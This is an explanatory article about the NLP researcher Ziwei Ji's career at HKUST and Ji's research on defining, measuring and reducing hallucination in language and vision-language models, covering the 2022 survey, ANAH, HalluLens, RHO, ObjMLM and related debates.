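# Ziwei Ji and doctoral research on hallucination at HKUST

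## Ziwei Ji's education, research group and positions

Ziwei Ji is a researcher in natural language processing who did doctoral research at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) from 2019 to 2025. Ji is known mostly for the article *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, which the journal ACM Computing Surveys accepted in November 2022. Ji is the first of its ten authors, and reported in 2024 that it had been cited more than 2,100 times. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026) cites the survey and two of Ji's later papers.

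A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. People use LLMs to answer questions and write text. Natural language generation (NLG) is the broader term for producing text by machine, including summaries, translations, answers and dialogue. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a more recent survey, defines hallucination as fluent content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". For example, a model might summarise a news report about a factory fire and add that three people died, when the report mentions no deaths.

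### From nanochannels to a thesis on hallucination

Before moving to language research, Ji studied for a bachelor's degree in Electronic Science and Technology at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, from September 2015 to June 2019. In a CV written during the doctorate, Ji reports a grade average of 3.97 out of 4.0 and a rank in the top 1% of the class. The CV also lists three National Scholarships, from 2016 to 2018, and a 2018 award from Hubei province for undergraduate research.

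Ji lists two physics papers from the Wuhan years, both about ions moving through openings a few nanometres wide. Ji was a middle author of the 2017 paper, in Applied Physics Letters, which concerned generators that draw power from ions crossing a pore in a molybdenum disulfide membrane, and the effect of the membrane's surface charge. Ji was first author of the 2018 paper, in Nanotechnology. It covered weak electrolytes, substances that split only partly into ions when dissolved, and how that partial splitting affects their flow through a nanochannel.

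In September 2019 Ji moved to Hong Kong for a PhD under Pascale Fung in HKUST's Department of Electronic and Computer Engineering. Fung holds chairs in both that department and Computer Science and Engineering, and her students there work on language.

Ji did two internships during the Hong Kong years. The first began in July 2023 at Shanghai AI Lab, where Ji worked as an applied scientist on evaluating and reducing hallucination in LLMs. Wenwei Zhang, Ji's mentor there, also co-authored ANAH, the hallucination dataset that Ji published in 2024.

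The second internship was in Paris. Ji's website describes it as a research scientist post but does not name the employer. It was probably Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, though the evidence is circumstantial. Yejin Bang, another of Fung's students, reports completing an internship at FAIR in Paris in April 2025. That year Bang and Ji published two papers together on hallucination, the HalluLens benchmark and a study of verbal uncertainty. Alan Schelten, Anthony Hartshorn, Cheng Zhang and Nicola Cancedda co-authored both papers but none of Ji's other conference papers in computational linguistics. Fung was a senior director at FAIR before 2026.

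Ji's thesis is titled *Why do Machines Make up Stuff? Hallucination in LLMs*. HKUST's examination notice, *Why do Machines Make up Stuff?*, gives a room and a time, three to six in the afternoon, but no date. Ji's website lists 2019 to 2025 for HKUST, though its introduction still says "Ph.D. candidate". The best available year for the end of the doctorate is therefore 2025, but the examination date is unknown. No public copy of the thesis has turned up so far.

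### CAiRE and the people Ji wrote with

Ji's other affiliation at HKUST was the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE), which describes itself as an interdisciplinary centre with faculty and students from all four of the university's schools. Fung directed it from 2018 to 2024. The associate directors listed on CAiRE's *Leadership* page come from different fields. Kellee Tsai is a political scientist, and Qifeng Chen is a computer scientist.

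Fung earned her doctorate in computer science at Columbia University and became known for her work on statistical NLP and conversational systems. Her listed research areas now include faithful and trustworthy AI, dialogue, vision-language models, languages with few digital resources, and machine learning for art. Ji has papers in all five, more because of how the group worked than because of any plan of Ji's, since doctoral students there constantly joined one another's projects.

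The ACL Anthology, the archive of the main computational linguistics conferences, lists sixteen papers on its author page for Ziwei Ji. Fung is a co-author of fourteen, all except ANAH and a 2026 paper on web agents. Samuel Cahyawijaya, Bryan Wilie and Tiezheng Yu each share six with Ji. Ji is first author of six of the sixteen. One of the other ten is NusaCrowd, a project led by Cahyawijaya that gathered 137 datasets for Indonesian languages. It has dozens of authors, so it is weak evidence of Ji's own interests.

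Four colleagues matter more to the hallucination work, or to what came just before it.

Nayeon Lee, the survey's second author, also worked with Ji on RHO, a method for more faithful dialogue, on a self-reflection method for medical answers, and on the group's evaluation of ChatGPT. Lee's PhD research under Fung also covered hallucination, along with fact-checking and bias mitigation. Lee then joined the chipmaker NVIDIA as a full-time research scientist in August 2023 (Lee, 2023).

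Yejin Bang collaborated with Ji the longest, from a fake-news paper in 2021 to the 2025 work on hallucination and world models. Bang led the ChatGPT evaluation, which won an Area Chair Award at the AACL conference in 2023. Both Bang and Ji list the award. Bang's doctoral thesis, unlike Ji's, is in HKUST's research portal. In *Can I trust AI?*, Bang treats avoiding hallucination as one part of trust, along with robustness across many kinds of user input and alignment with human values. In May 2025 Bang was looking for a full-time job. The bibliography *Yejin Bang* lists a further paper from January 2026, on a large dataset of actions in video.

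An old member list of the Human Language Technology Centre includes Andrea Madotto as a research assistant in Fung's language laboratory. Madotto co-wrote the survey and VScript, a system for generating film scripts, with Ji.

Etsuko Ishii also co-authored both of those, as well as the self-reflection paper and a later study of LLMs' internal states. Ishii led another paper with Ji, *Contrastive Learning for Inference in Dialogue* (Ishii, Xu and colleagues, 2023), on what a listener can infer from a conversation. They found that models did much worse when the inference needed information missing from the dialogue than when the dialogue contained everything needed. Showing the models wrong inferences alongside right ones during training helped.

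### Before hallucination

Ji's first NLP paper, *Multi-hop Question Generation with Graph Convolutional Network* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2020), presents a system designed to generate questions that a reader can answer only by combining facts from several paragraphs. The system reads the text in repeated passes and uses a graph network to carry information between connected parts. In a human evaluation, it beat the strongest earlier system by 20.8% on whether the questions needed more than one step to answer.

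The next paper, *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (Bang, Ishii and colleagues, 2021), examined whether a fake-news detector still works on material unlike its training data. Ji's curriculum vitae marks the four student authors as equal contributors. Around the same time, Ji co-authored CrossNER, which evaluated how well systems that identify names of people, places and other entities carry over from one subject area to another. Both papers concern models that do well on familiar data but fail elsewhere.

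*VScript* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) was Ji's first NLP paper as first author. The work ran from February 2021 to February 2022, with the Central Academy of Fine Arts in Beijing, where Fung is a visiting professor. A user of the system picks a genre and types a few opening words. The system then writes a plot, expands it into dialogue and scene descriptions, and retrieves video clips to match. For the dialogue, Ji and colleagues trained a model to do the reverse of summarisation, expanding a few lines into a conversation. The system was shown at the Pingyao International Film Festival and in an exhibition of the artist Xu Bing.

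No interview or essay by Ji explains the move from VScript to hallucination. It may have been a reaction to the difference between script generators, which need to make things up, and summarisers or medical chatbots, which must not. By Ji's own dates, Ji worked on hallucination almost without a break from the second half of 2022. A project on hallucination in dialogue started in August 2022 and one on image captions a month later. The ChatGPT evaluation took up January and February 2023, the medical work ran from then until June, and the Shanghai internship followed in July. On the website Ji describes the aim as improving "generation tasks' faithfulness", meaning how well the output agrees with the material it is supposed to be based on.

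### Values and world models

Two lines of later work address topics other than hallucination. One concerns the values that LLMs express. In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced UniVaR, which converts a model's answers on value-laden matters into a long list of numbers that marks a position in an abstract space. Models or languages whose answers reflect similar values should be close together in that space. The team trained the representation on the output of eight LLMs, without human labels, and then applied it to fifteen to compare how they prioritise values across 25 languages and cultures. The method needs only a model's written output, so it works on commercial systems whose internals are secret. This also means that it captures only the values a model expresses, which could differ from how the model behaves.

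The other line of research concerns world models, which predict what will follow from an action and so let a system test a plan before carrying it out. The bibliography site CSAuthors lists two such papers from 2025 under *Ziwei Ji*. *WorldPrediction*, from June, is a benchmark for predicting and planning long procedures at a high level. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, from September, applies a model of images and text to planning. Bang co-authored both.

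A third paper, *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), came in January 2026, with almost entirely different authors. It concerns the training of web agents, LLMs that operate a browser to complete tasks. These agents improve by trial and error, but on the live internet this is slow, and an agent may buy something or change an account by accident. Ding and colleagues replaced the website with a second LLM, called a world model, which predicts the next page from a text outline of the current page and the agent's latest click or keystroke. Since one click usually alters only a small part of a page, they trained the world model to describe the change, which it then applies to the old page. The training examples came from recorded browsing sessions.

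The agent practises on these imagined pages. At the end of each session, a model judges whether the agent completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the agent's actions in the better sessions more likely. It weighs each session as a whole, using the ratio (π_new(y) / π_old(y))^(1/|y|), where y is everything the agent wrote during the session, |y| is its length in tokens, and π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the updated and earlier agents assign to it. A limit on the ratio's effect keeps any one update from changing the agent too much. Ding and colleagues also randomly mixed in real sessions by expert users to stabilize the training.

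DynaWeb reports consistent gains over leading open-source agents on two standard tests, WebArena (812 tasks on simulated sites) and WebVoyager (643 tasks on fifteen live sites). An obvious weakness is that both the imitation website and the judge are language models, so the agent can learn from inaccurate pages and from failures wrongly marked as successes. The real sessions should reduce the effect of these errors but not eliminate it. DynaWeb later appeared at EMNLP 2026, one of the main NLP conferences. Ji is fourth of its ten authors.

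### After the doctorate

DynaWeb is also the latest evidence of where Ji works. It still lists HKUST as Ji's affiliation, but authors often keep listing the institution where they did the work after they leave, so this does not show that Ji was employed there in January 2026. None of the sources found mentions a job after the PhD.

Fung is now co-founder and chief research and innovation officer of AMI Labs, a company that builds world models, with Yann LeCun as its executive chairman. At least two of Ji's co-authors from HKUST have also joined. An unofficial staff chart by the French Tech Journal lists Delong Chen, who worked on UniVaR, and Willy Chung, who worked on the ChatGPT evaluation. The chart does not list Ji, but the journal compiled it from public announcements and LinkedIn, so the omission doesn't rule out that Ji joined. Ji has written papers on world models, but they don't show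 whether Ji works at the company.

### A namesake in optimisation theory

Another machine learning researcher named Ziwei Ji wrote with Matus Telgarsky on optimisation theory, the mathematics of how neural networks learn, and some profile sites have merged the two people. Rankless' *Ziwei Ji*, a profile built automatically from the OpenAlex database, lists the hallucination survey alongside *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* and six similar papers. Those seven papers account for 44 of the profile's roughly 2,100 citations, so they barely change the total, but they do affect the description of Ji's research, which gives stochastic gradient optimisation as a main topic. The profile also lists the journal Surgical Endoscopy, which is absent from Ji's own publication list, so it may include a third person's work.

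The safest check is to look at each paper's affiliations and co-authors. An HKUST paper co-authored by Fung, Bang or Cahyawijaya can safely be attributed to the HKUST Ziwei Ji. DynaWeb has none of these three co-authors, but it lists Ji's affiliation as HKUST, and its last author, Lei Yu, also worked on the verbal uncertainty paper. CSAuthors lists the two researchers separately and has at least 27 entries for the HKUST one between 2020 and 2025. That count slightly overstates the number of papers, because RHO, VScript and the self-reflection paper each appear twice, as a preprint and in conference proceedings. Surnames alone can mislead even within the literature on hallucination. The reference list of *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* has a paper by Lanlan Ji, on detecting hallucination in financial documents, directly above the survey by Ziwei Ji.

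## Defining and measuring hallucination

### The 2022 survey

Researchers first studied hallucination separately in summarisation, translation and dialogue. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) brought this work together. It appeared online in February 2022 and in a journal in March 2023. The survey defines hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The source is whatever the system works from, such as an article to summarise or a sentence to translate. The term came from computer vision, where it was first used in a positive sense, for example to describe adding plausible detail to a low-resolution picture.

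Ji and colleagues distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations, following earlier work on summarisation. In one of their examples, an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely before the end of the year, although clinical trials have started. A summary that dates the Ebola approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, because the date contradicts the article. Adding "China has already started clinical trials" is an extrinsic hallucination, because the article neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

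The sentence about China may well be true. Ji and colleagues therefore separated faithfulness to the source from factuality, or agreement with facts about the world. They noted that a true addition can make a text more informative, but that most researchers treat such additions with caution because they cannot be checked against the source.

The survey traces hallucination partly to training data. WikiBio, for example, is a dataset for teaching models to write a biography from the box of facts beside a Wikipedia article. Its builders used the article's first sentence as the target biography, but 62% of those sentences contain information missing from the box, so a model trained on them learns to add information it wasn't given.

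Other causes lie in training and use. A model may represent its input incorrectly, or attend to the wrong part of it while writing. Choosing randomly among the few most likely words makes text more varied, but is also associated with more hallucination. In training, a model usually predicts each word from correct preceding text, whereas in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Large models also tend to favour memorised information over what the user gave them. This probably matters more now than in 2022, since people often ask LLMs questions without giving them any source.

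The usual scores for summaries count the words a summary shares with a reference text, but systems that scored well still hallucinated in 25% of their summaries. Ji and colleagues described several alternatives. The simplest measures word overlap with the source. Another extracts facts from both texts and compares them, which would catch a mismatch such as "born in 1961" and "born in 1963". A third generates questions from the output and checks whether the source gives the same answers. Other methods use a classifier to predict whether the source implies the output.

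One method compares two language models, one of which sees the source x while the other doesn't. It counts a word y_t as hallucinated when

p(y_t | y_<t) > p(y_t | y_<t, x),

where y_<t is the text so far. In other words, seeing the source made the word less likely. The share of such words is the hallucination score. All the methods that rely on models inherit those models' errors, which is why researchers still used human judges so often.

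The second half of the survey covers summarisation, dialogue, question answering, descriptions of data, translation, and text about images. Standards differ between these tasks. A summary should add nothing to its source, but researchers tolerate more invention from a chatbot because it also has to be engaging.

The reading list Awesome LLM Papers shows an undated count of 1,780 citations for the survey. Ji reported a higher figure in 2024, and the current total is probably well above both.

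### Source, training data or world

The survey's definition works best when there is a source. Ji and colleagues reported that when questions came without a document, researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source, which makes faithfulness harder to distinguish from factuality. An evaluator has to decide whether to check an answer against the input, the model's training data or the world.

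*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between hallucination and failures of factuality with questions about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 might answer in December 2024 that Tokyo hosted the latest Games. This is out of date, since Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it agrees with the model's training data, so Bang and colleagues call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. If a user supplies a document placing the 2024 Games on Mars and asks what the document says, a model that answers Paris is factually correct but has hallucinated, because its answer contradicts the input.

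Researchers can check a model's output against its input, facts about the world, or its training data. Checking against the input is easiest, but it only works for tasks that provide one. Users mostly care whether the output is true of the world, but somebody has to decide what the facts are, and facts change. Training data is the fairest test of whether a model made something up, but developers rarely publish it.

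### Two early evaluations

Two projects from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT a few months after its release, on 23 datasets covering eight kinds of language task. Ji was eighth of thirteen authors. ChatGPT beat earlier LLMs on most tasks when none of them had task-specific training. The team judged it an unreliable reasoner. It averaged 63.41% over ten categories of reasoning, but that score is not useful for judging models in late 2026.

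In the other project, *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) asked models about objects absent from a photograph, so that the right answer was a word like "none" or "nowhere". Such questions made up only about 0.4% of existing datasets. To create more, the team gave ChatGPT a photograph's caption and object labels and asked it to list objects that would suit the scene but weren't there. They put these into question templates, and ChatGPT reworded the results. Human judges found about 92% of the questions valid, and the final set had 29,500.

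All ten models scored below 10% when the answer had to match the expected word exactly. The best, GIT, scored 9.51%, rising to 17.92% when any of a short list of negative words was accepted. But a model that replied "There is no spoon in the picture" got zero on both measures, as Lovenia and colleagues acknowledge. The scores therefore reflect the wording of answers as well as hallucination, and the models probably did better than their scores suggest. A more convincing result is that models trained on visual questions did worse when the absent object suited the scene, which wording alone would not easily explain.

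The closest recent comparison uses worlds described in text instead of photographs. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) asked models about small grid worlds, chess positions and command-line sessions, where a program can work out the right answers. In the grid worlds, GPT-4o was wrong on 10.0% of questions about things directly in view, the newer GPT-5.5 on 0.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 3.7%. Questions about what an action would cause were much harder, and GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than GPT-4o on them, with 25.3% wrong compared with 29.0%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

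### ANAH: marking one sentence at a time

Most early LLM benchmarks labelled a whole answer as hallucinated or not, which doesn't show where it went wrong. Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH*, which came out of Ji's Shanghai internship, labelled every sentence. One of their questions asks about Omar Khayyam's contributions to mathematics. The second sentence of a model's answer credits Khayyam with a book called "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". The annotation has three steps:

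1. Find the relevant fragment of a reference document. Here it is a list of Khayyam's surviving mathematical works, which includes *On the division of a quadrant of a circle*.
2. Judge the sentence against the fragment. The title is wrong, so the label is "contradictory".
3. Correct the text by putting in the right title.

The next sentence credits Khayyam with helping develop the decimal system. The reference doesn't mention this, so the label is "unverifiable" and the correction deletes the claim. The answer ends with a hope that the reply is helpful, which gets the label "no fact".

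A person typically needed 20 minutes to annotate one answer, so GPT-4 drafted the annotations and people checked and revised them. The dataset has about 12,000 annotated sentences from 4,300 answers, in English and Chinese, on more than 700 topics. GPT-4's draft labels agreed with the final human labels 86.97% of the time.

Ji and colleagues also used the labels to test whether errors accumulate within an answer. In English, a sentence had a 58.51% chance of containing a hallucination if an earlier sentence did, and a 14.61% chance otherwise. The Chinese figures were 52.54% and 17.2%. They took this to confirm a snowball effect, in which one error leads to the next.

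The gap is weaker evidence of snowballing than it appears, because the dataset mixes two kinds of answer. GPT-3.5 wrote half of the answers with the reference document supplied, and about 9% of its English sentences were hallucinated. An early InternLM model wrote the other half without the document, and about 57% of its English sentences were hallucinated. If errors never spread and each sentence had its model's average chance of being wrong, then in an equal mix a sentence would still be wrong about 51% of the time after an error and about 24% of the time after a correct sentence. Ji and colleagues give one pair of figures per language, apparently with both kinds of answer pooled, so much of the effect could come from the mixing. Snowballing is still plausible, but a proper test would compare answers from the same model under the same conditions.

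*ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) scaled the method up by having an annotating model label data that it was then trained on. Ji's website lists Ji first on this paper, but the paper lists Yuzhe Gu first and Ji second, with a note that they contributed equally. The original *ANAH* paper lists Ji first and Gu second, with the same note.

The process alternates between labelling and training. The current annotator labels each new sentence several times, and the system keeps the most common label. Among the reference fragments that came with that label, it keeps the one most similar on average to the others. It then trains a new annotator on the enlarged dataset to label the next batch. Gu and colleagues first added answers from 13 more models to the existing questions, and then added new topics.

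The dataset grew from 12,188 annotated sentences to 209,241 and then to 822,520. The annotator's accuracy on a held-out part of ANAH rose from 84.85% to 88.18% and then 89.55%, against 86.97% for GPT-4. The final annotator has 7 billion parameters, so it takes much less compute to run. The comparison may favour GPT-4, because it drafted the labels that people then corrected, and Gu and colleagues observe that people tend to leave drafts alone. But their annotator had the advantage of training on the same kind of data. It scored 81.54% on HaluEval and 94.44% on HalluQA, two datasets it had not trained on.

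### HalluLens: checking against training data

ANAH needs a reference document for every answer. HalluLens covers the case where the model has no such document and must answer from memory. Bang and Ji worked on HalluLens as interns at FAIR, according to a footnote.

Bang and colleagues kept the survey's two terms but redefined them. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data. Their intrinsic type includes statements that the input neither supports nor contradicts, so the survey's sentence about China, its standard example of an extrinsic hallucination, now seems to count as intrinsic.

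HalluLens is also designed to limit leakage, which happens when test questions end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. It regenerates the questions for its three extrinsic tasks for each evaluation.

PreciseWikiQA consists of 5,000 short factual questions. The system picks 500 Wikipedia pages from each of ten difficulty levels, which are based on how central a page is in Wikipedia's network of links. An LLM writes a question from one section of each page and, in a separate step, answers it from the same text. In a sample, about 97% of these reference answers were correct. Scores varied little between three newly generated sets of questions.

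LongWiki has 250 questions that each need an answer of at least a paragraph. A model splits each answer into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. The score, F1@32, combines the share of claims that Wikipedia supports with the number of supported claims out of a target of 32, so the model being tested can't score well just by writing very little.

The questions in NonExistentRefusal are about things that don't exist, so the right response is to say so or decline. Some names recombine parts of real species or medicine names, as in "Penapis lusitanica". LLMs invented the others, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and a web search was used to check that they weren't real.

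This table shows seven of the thirteen models that Bang and colleagues tested. All figures are percentages. The first three columns give results for PreciseWikiQA, and the last gives the average share of invented things that a model treated as real.

| Model | Refused | Wrong when it answered | Correct overall | LongWiki F1@32 | Accepted invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 75.8 | 42.3 |
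| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 62.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 60.0 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 51.0 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 19.0 | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.9 | 78.1 | 18.4 | 60.1 | 29.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 17.3 | 46.1 | 86.4 |

These models are now old, but their results still show the trade-off between answering and refusing. GPT-4o answered the most questions correctly, but it also got about 43% of all the short questions wrong, compared with about 12% for Llama 3.1 405B, which refused more than half of them. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

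The recombined names fooled every model more often than the invented ones did. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the former and 18.7% of the latter. (Bang and colleagues' text describes the invented names as the harder set, but their own figures show the opposite.)

For intrinsic hallucination, HalluLens relies on existing tests, including ANAH-v2. Another, a summarization leaderboard run by the company Vectara, listed GPT-4o with a hallucination rate of 1.5% in December 2024. The same model could therefore appear almost free of hallucination or very unreliable, depending on whether the test gave it a source text.

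The extrinsic tasks have a weakness in that they use Wikipedia as a proxy for the training data. Bang and colleagues don't count an answer as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, but PreciseWikiQA marks an answer wrong whenever it disagrees with Wikipedia, even if the model learned it from another page. In practice, the task is close to a factuality test with questions the model should be able to answer, and models ranked similarly on it and on SimpleQA, an established factuality test. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) defends the use of Wikipedia as an approximation that is at least documented, whereas other benchmarks leave the assumption implicit.

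That paper uses all three extrinsic tasks. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses two of them and tests intrinsic hallucination separately, with questions about supplied passages. So other researchers have adopted both the benchmark and its distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination.

### The dispute over definitions

There is good evidence that the field uses the word "hallucination" inconsistently. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (2025) reviewed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged hallucinations. The studies had no consistent definition, and many left out basic details such as the instructions given to the judges or how much the judges agreed. Two reports of a 20% drop in hallucinations may therefore refer to different things.

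HalluLens was partly a response to this problem, and its main objection was to counting any factual error as a hallucination. That practice continues in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (2026), whose definition includes conflict with established world knowledge, and in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, whose definition includes factual inaccuracy. Bang and colleagues' best argument for separating hallucination from factual error is that the remedies differ. Getting a model to say when it lacks an answer reduces hallucination without adding to its information, but an outdated model needs new information.

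*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* instead defines a hallucination as a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt. Only 35% of the papers in its audit defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

The paper also proposes testing an error by rewording the question or changing the settings. If any attempt produces the right answer, the model had the knowledge and the error is a "semantic illusion". If every attempt gives a confident wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation". About ten rewordings are enough for fairly stable labels. The distinction is useful because existing remedies worked much better on semantic illusions.

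This conflicts directly with HalluLens, which does not count a model as hallucinating when it confidently and repeatedly gives the outdated answer Tokyo. The other paper counts this as hallucination because it names outdated training data as one cause of confabulation. HalluLens separates outright refusals from wrong answers but handles partial doubt less well. Claude models sometimes described an invented species and then added that this was all they could confidently say, and HalluLens counted such replies as failures.

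Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to fit all the definitions into one. An evaluator first specifies a reference world W, which could be a document, a database or the real world. The evaluator also states which part of it is relevant to the input x, and adds a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim c in the output then comes out as true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false:

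T_{W,P}(x, c) = false for some c.

Under this definition, the two sides of the disagreement about Tokyo have chosen different reference worlds. The definition doesn't settle which world to use, and it fits the survey less well than Liu and colleagues suggest. The survey's extrinsic hallucinations are claims that the source can neither confirm nor refute, so they would be classed as unknown and wouldn't count as hallucinations. The same is true of ANAH's "unverifiable" sentences. An evaluator could count both by declaring the source complete, so that anything missing from it is false, but then a true remark about China's vaccine trials would be classed as false.

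Liu and colleagues criticize HalluLens on more practical grounds. Its extrinsic tasks judge one reply at a time against a fixed reference, but LLMs increasingly work as agents, taking many steps in an environment that changes as they act. If an agent edits a file and then reports the old contents, checking its report against Wikipedia or the training data would not reveal the error.

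## Reducing hallucination in dialogue, medical answers and image captions

In 2022 and 2023, Ji worked on three methods for reducing hallucination, all of which appeared at major NLP conferences in 2023. The dialogue method gave the model a set of facts to base its output on, and the image captioning method gave it a photograph. The method for medical questions relied on what the model had already learned, and researchers still disagree about how well this approach can work.

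### RHO: tying dialogue to a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "No Strings Attached, starred actors, Natalie Portman". A chatbot that receives such facts can still contradict or add to them. In *RHO (ρ)*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022) attributed this partly to the difference in form between a graph and ordinary text, which makes it hard for a model to connect the two.

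They built RHO on BART, a fairly small language model, and tested it on OpenDialKG, a collection of conversations annotated with the facts behind them. In one turn, a user asks "Do you like Natalie Portman?" and the system receives two facts: Portman starred in No Strings Attached, and the film is a romantic comedy. RHO then works in four steps:

1. It writes the facts out as text and puts them before the conversation.
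2. It links the name "Natalie Portman" to the matching entry in the graph. An algorithm called TransE has already given every entry and relation a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its connections. RHO adds the entry's vector to the vectors of the words in the name.
3. It compares each of those words with all the supplied facts and adds a blend of the facts, weighted by relevance.
4. It writes several candidate replies. A second model, trained to walk through the graph from fact to fact, estimates how well each reply fits a path through the supplied facts, and RHO picks the best.

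After the third step, the vector for a linked word is

w + w_local + w_global, with w_global = softmax(w·Kᵀ / √d) K.

Here w is the word's original vector, w_local comes from the graph entry, K holds one vector per fact, and d is the length of w. The softmax function turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1.

Without re-ranking, its fourth step, RHO generated a reply stating that Portman starred in No Strings Attached. With re-ranking, the reply also included the film's genre, romantic comedy. Both replies are faithful, so in this case re-ranking made the reply more complete but no more accurate.

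The headline result is a 17.54% gain on FeQA, a measure that Durmus, He and Diab introduced in *FEQA* (2020) for judging summaries. Like the question-based checks in the 2022 survey, FeQA generates questions from the output and answers them from the source. Its score is the average word overlap between the two sets of answers. In one of their examples, a summary says that the world's oldest person died on March 5, 1898, which the article gives as her date of birth. A question about when she died would get a different answer from the article. (RHO's appendix describes the questions as coming from the source, but the team used the original FeQA code, so this is probably a slip.)

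RHO scored 47.99, compared with 40.83 for a system that combined GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter, an earlier method that replaces doubtful names with ones from the graph. The gain is about 7 points, or 17.54% in relative terms. BART with Neural Path Hunter is a fairer comparison, since RHO also uses BART. That combination scored 42.41, which makes RHO's relative gain about 13%.

Human judges rated 100 replies from each system and found 81.67% of RHO's faithful, compared with 72.67% for the GPT-2 system and 75% for the BART system. Re-ranking contributed only one percentage point. Most of RHO's gain over the GPT-2 system came from fewer unsupported additions, which fell from 18% to 10% of replies, while contradictions fell from 8.67% to 7.67%.

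RHO's accuracy depends on the facts it receives. When a user asked about the genre of Windtalkers, the graph supplied only the fact that Nicolas Cage starred in it, and RHO wrongly answered that it was science fiction. In another conversation it replied that The Rise of Theodore Roosevelt "has genre Autobiography". Ji and colleagues criticised this reply as mechanical. It is also false, because the book is a biography by Edmund Morris and RHO repeated an error in the graph. The test also supplied relevant facts for every turn, so it doesn't measure how well a system would find them, which is much of the difficulty in practice.

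### Objects that aren't in the picture

In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied captions that mention objects missing from the image. Ji was third of the five authors. They measured the share of captions with at least one such object, called CHAIR_s. For recent models it was about 10% on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. The NOPE benchmark later addressed the same problem.

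The usual caption scores, such as CIDEr, reward similarity to captions that people wrote, so a caption can score well by naming enough of the right objects even if it also names one that isn't in the image. Developers often train a captioning model further with CIDEr as the reward, which can make it hallucinate more. For VinVL Base, this training raised CIDEr on COCO from 129.3 to 140.4 and CHAIR_s from 10.0% to 10.9%. On NoCaps, where the images contain less familiar objects, CHAIR_s rose from 21.2% to 32.1%. One NoCaps image shows a green bin with an orange face on it. VinVL described the face correctly before the extra training, but afterwards it described a picture of a dog instead.

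Dai and colleagues suspected that the reward pushes models towards riskier detail. However, for OFA Large, a stronger model, the same training increased hallucination on NoCaps but slightly reduced it on COCO.

ObjMLM is an extra training task meant to reduce object hallucination in captions. It hides the name of every object in a caption that also appears in the picture, so "a dog on a couch" becomes "a blank on a blank", and the model has to fill the gaps using the image. This should strengthen the link between object words and what is visible. Adding ObjMLM to pre-training on three million image-text pairs cut CHAIR_s on COCO from 10.9% to 9.0%, the reported 17.4% reduction. On NoCaps it fell from 14.5% to 13.1%, or about 10%. Hiding a random 15% of words instead reduced CHAIR_s by only 1.7%, so the choice of object words mattered. CIDEr, the standard score, also rose slightly with ObjMLM.

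The choice of training data had a larger effect. Without ObjMLM, pre-training on Visual Genome, whose short captions each describe one part of an image, cut CHAIR_s on NoCaps from 33.5% to 13.9%. Part of this drop may be because the model also named slightly fewer objects.

The main weakness of the ObjMLM result is that the team chose which words to hide using the object lists of COCO and NoCaps, the two datasets they also used for testing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about objects outside those lists, and none about wrong colours, numbers or actions.

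### Self-reflection for medical questions

People often ask medical questions without supplying a document for the model to use. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, tested whether a model could improve its answers by reviewing them. They began with three general models (Vicuna, Alpaca-LoRA and ChatGPT) and two medical models (MedAlpaca and Robin-medical). The questions came from PubMedQA, MedQuAD, MEDIQA2019, LiveMedQA2017 and MASH-QA. In one typical error, a model answered that Noonan syndrome is not inherited, when a parent with the condition has a 50% chance of passing it to each child.

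Robin-medical wrote such poor answers that the team dropped it. The other four models went through this loop:

1. The model writes background knowledge relevant to the question.
2. A scorer rates the text for factuality. If the score is too low, the model receives the score and a request to make the text more factual, usually up to three times.
3. The model answers the question using the final text.
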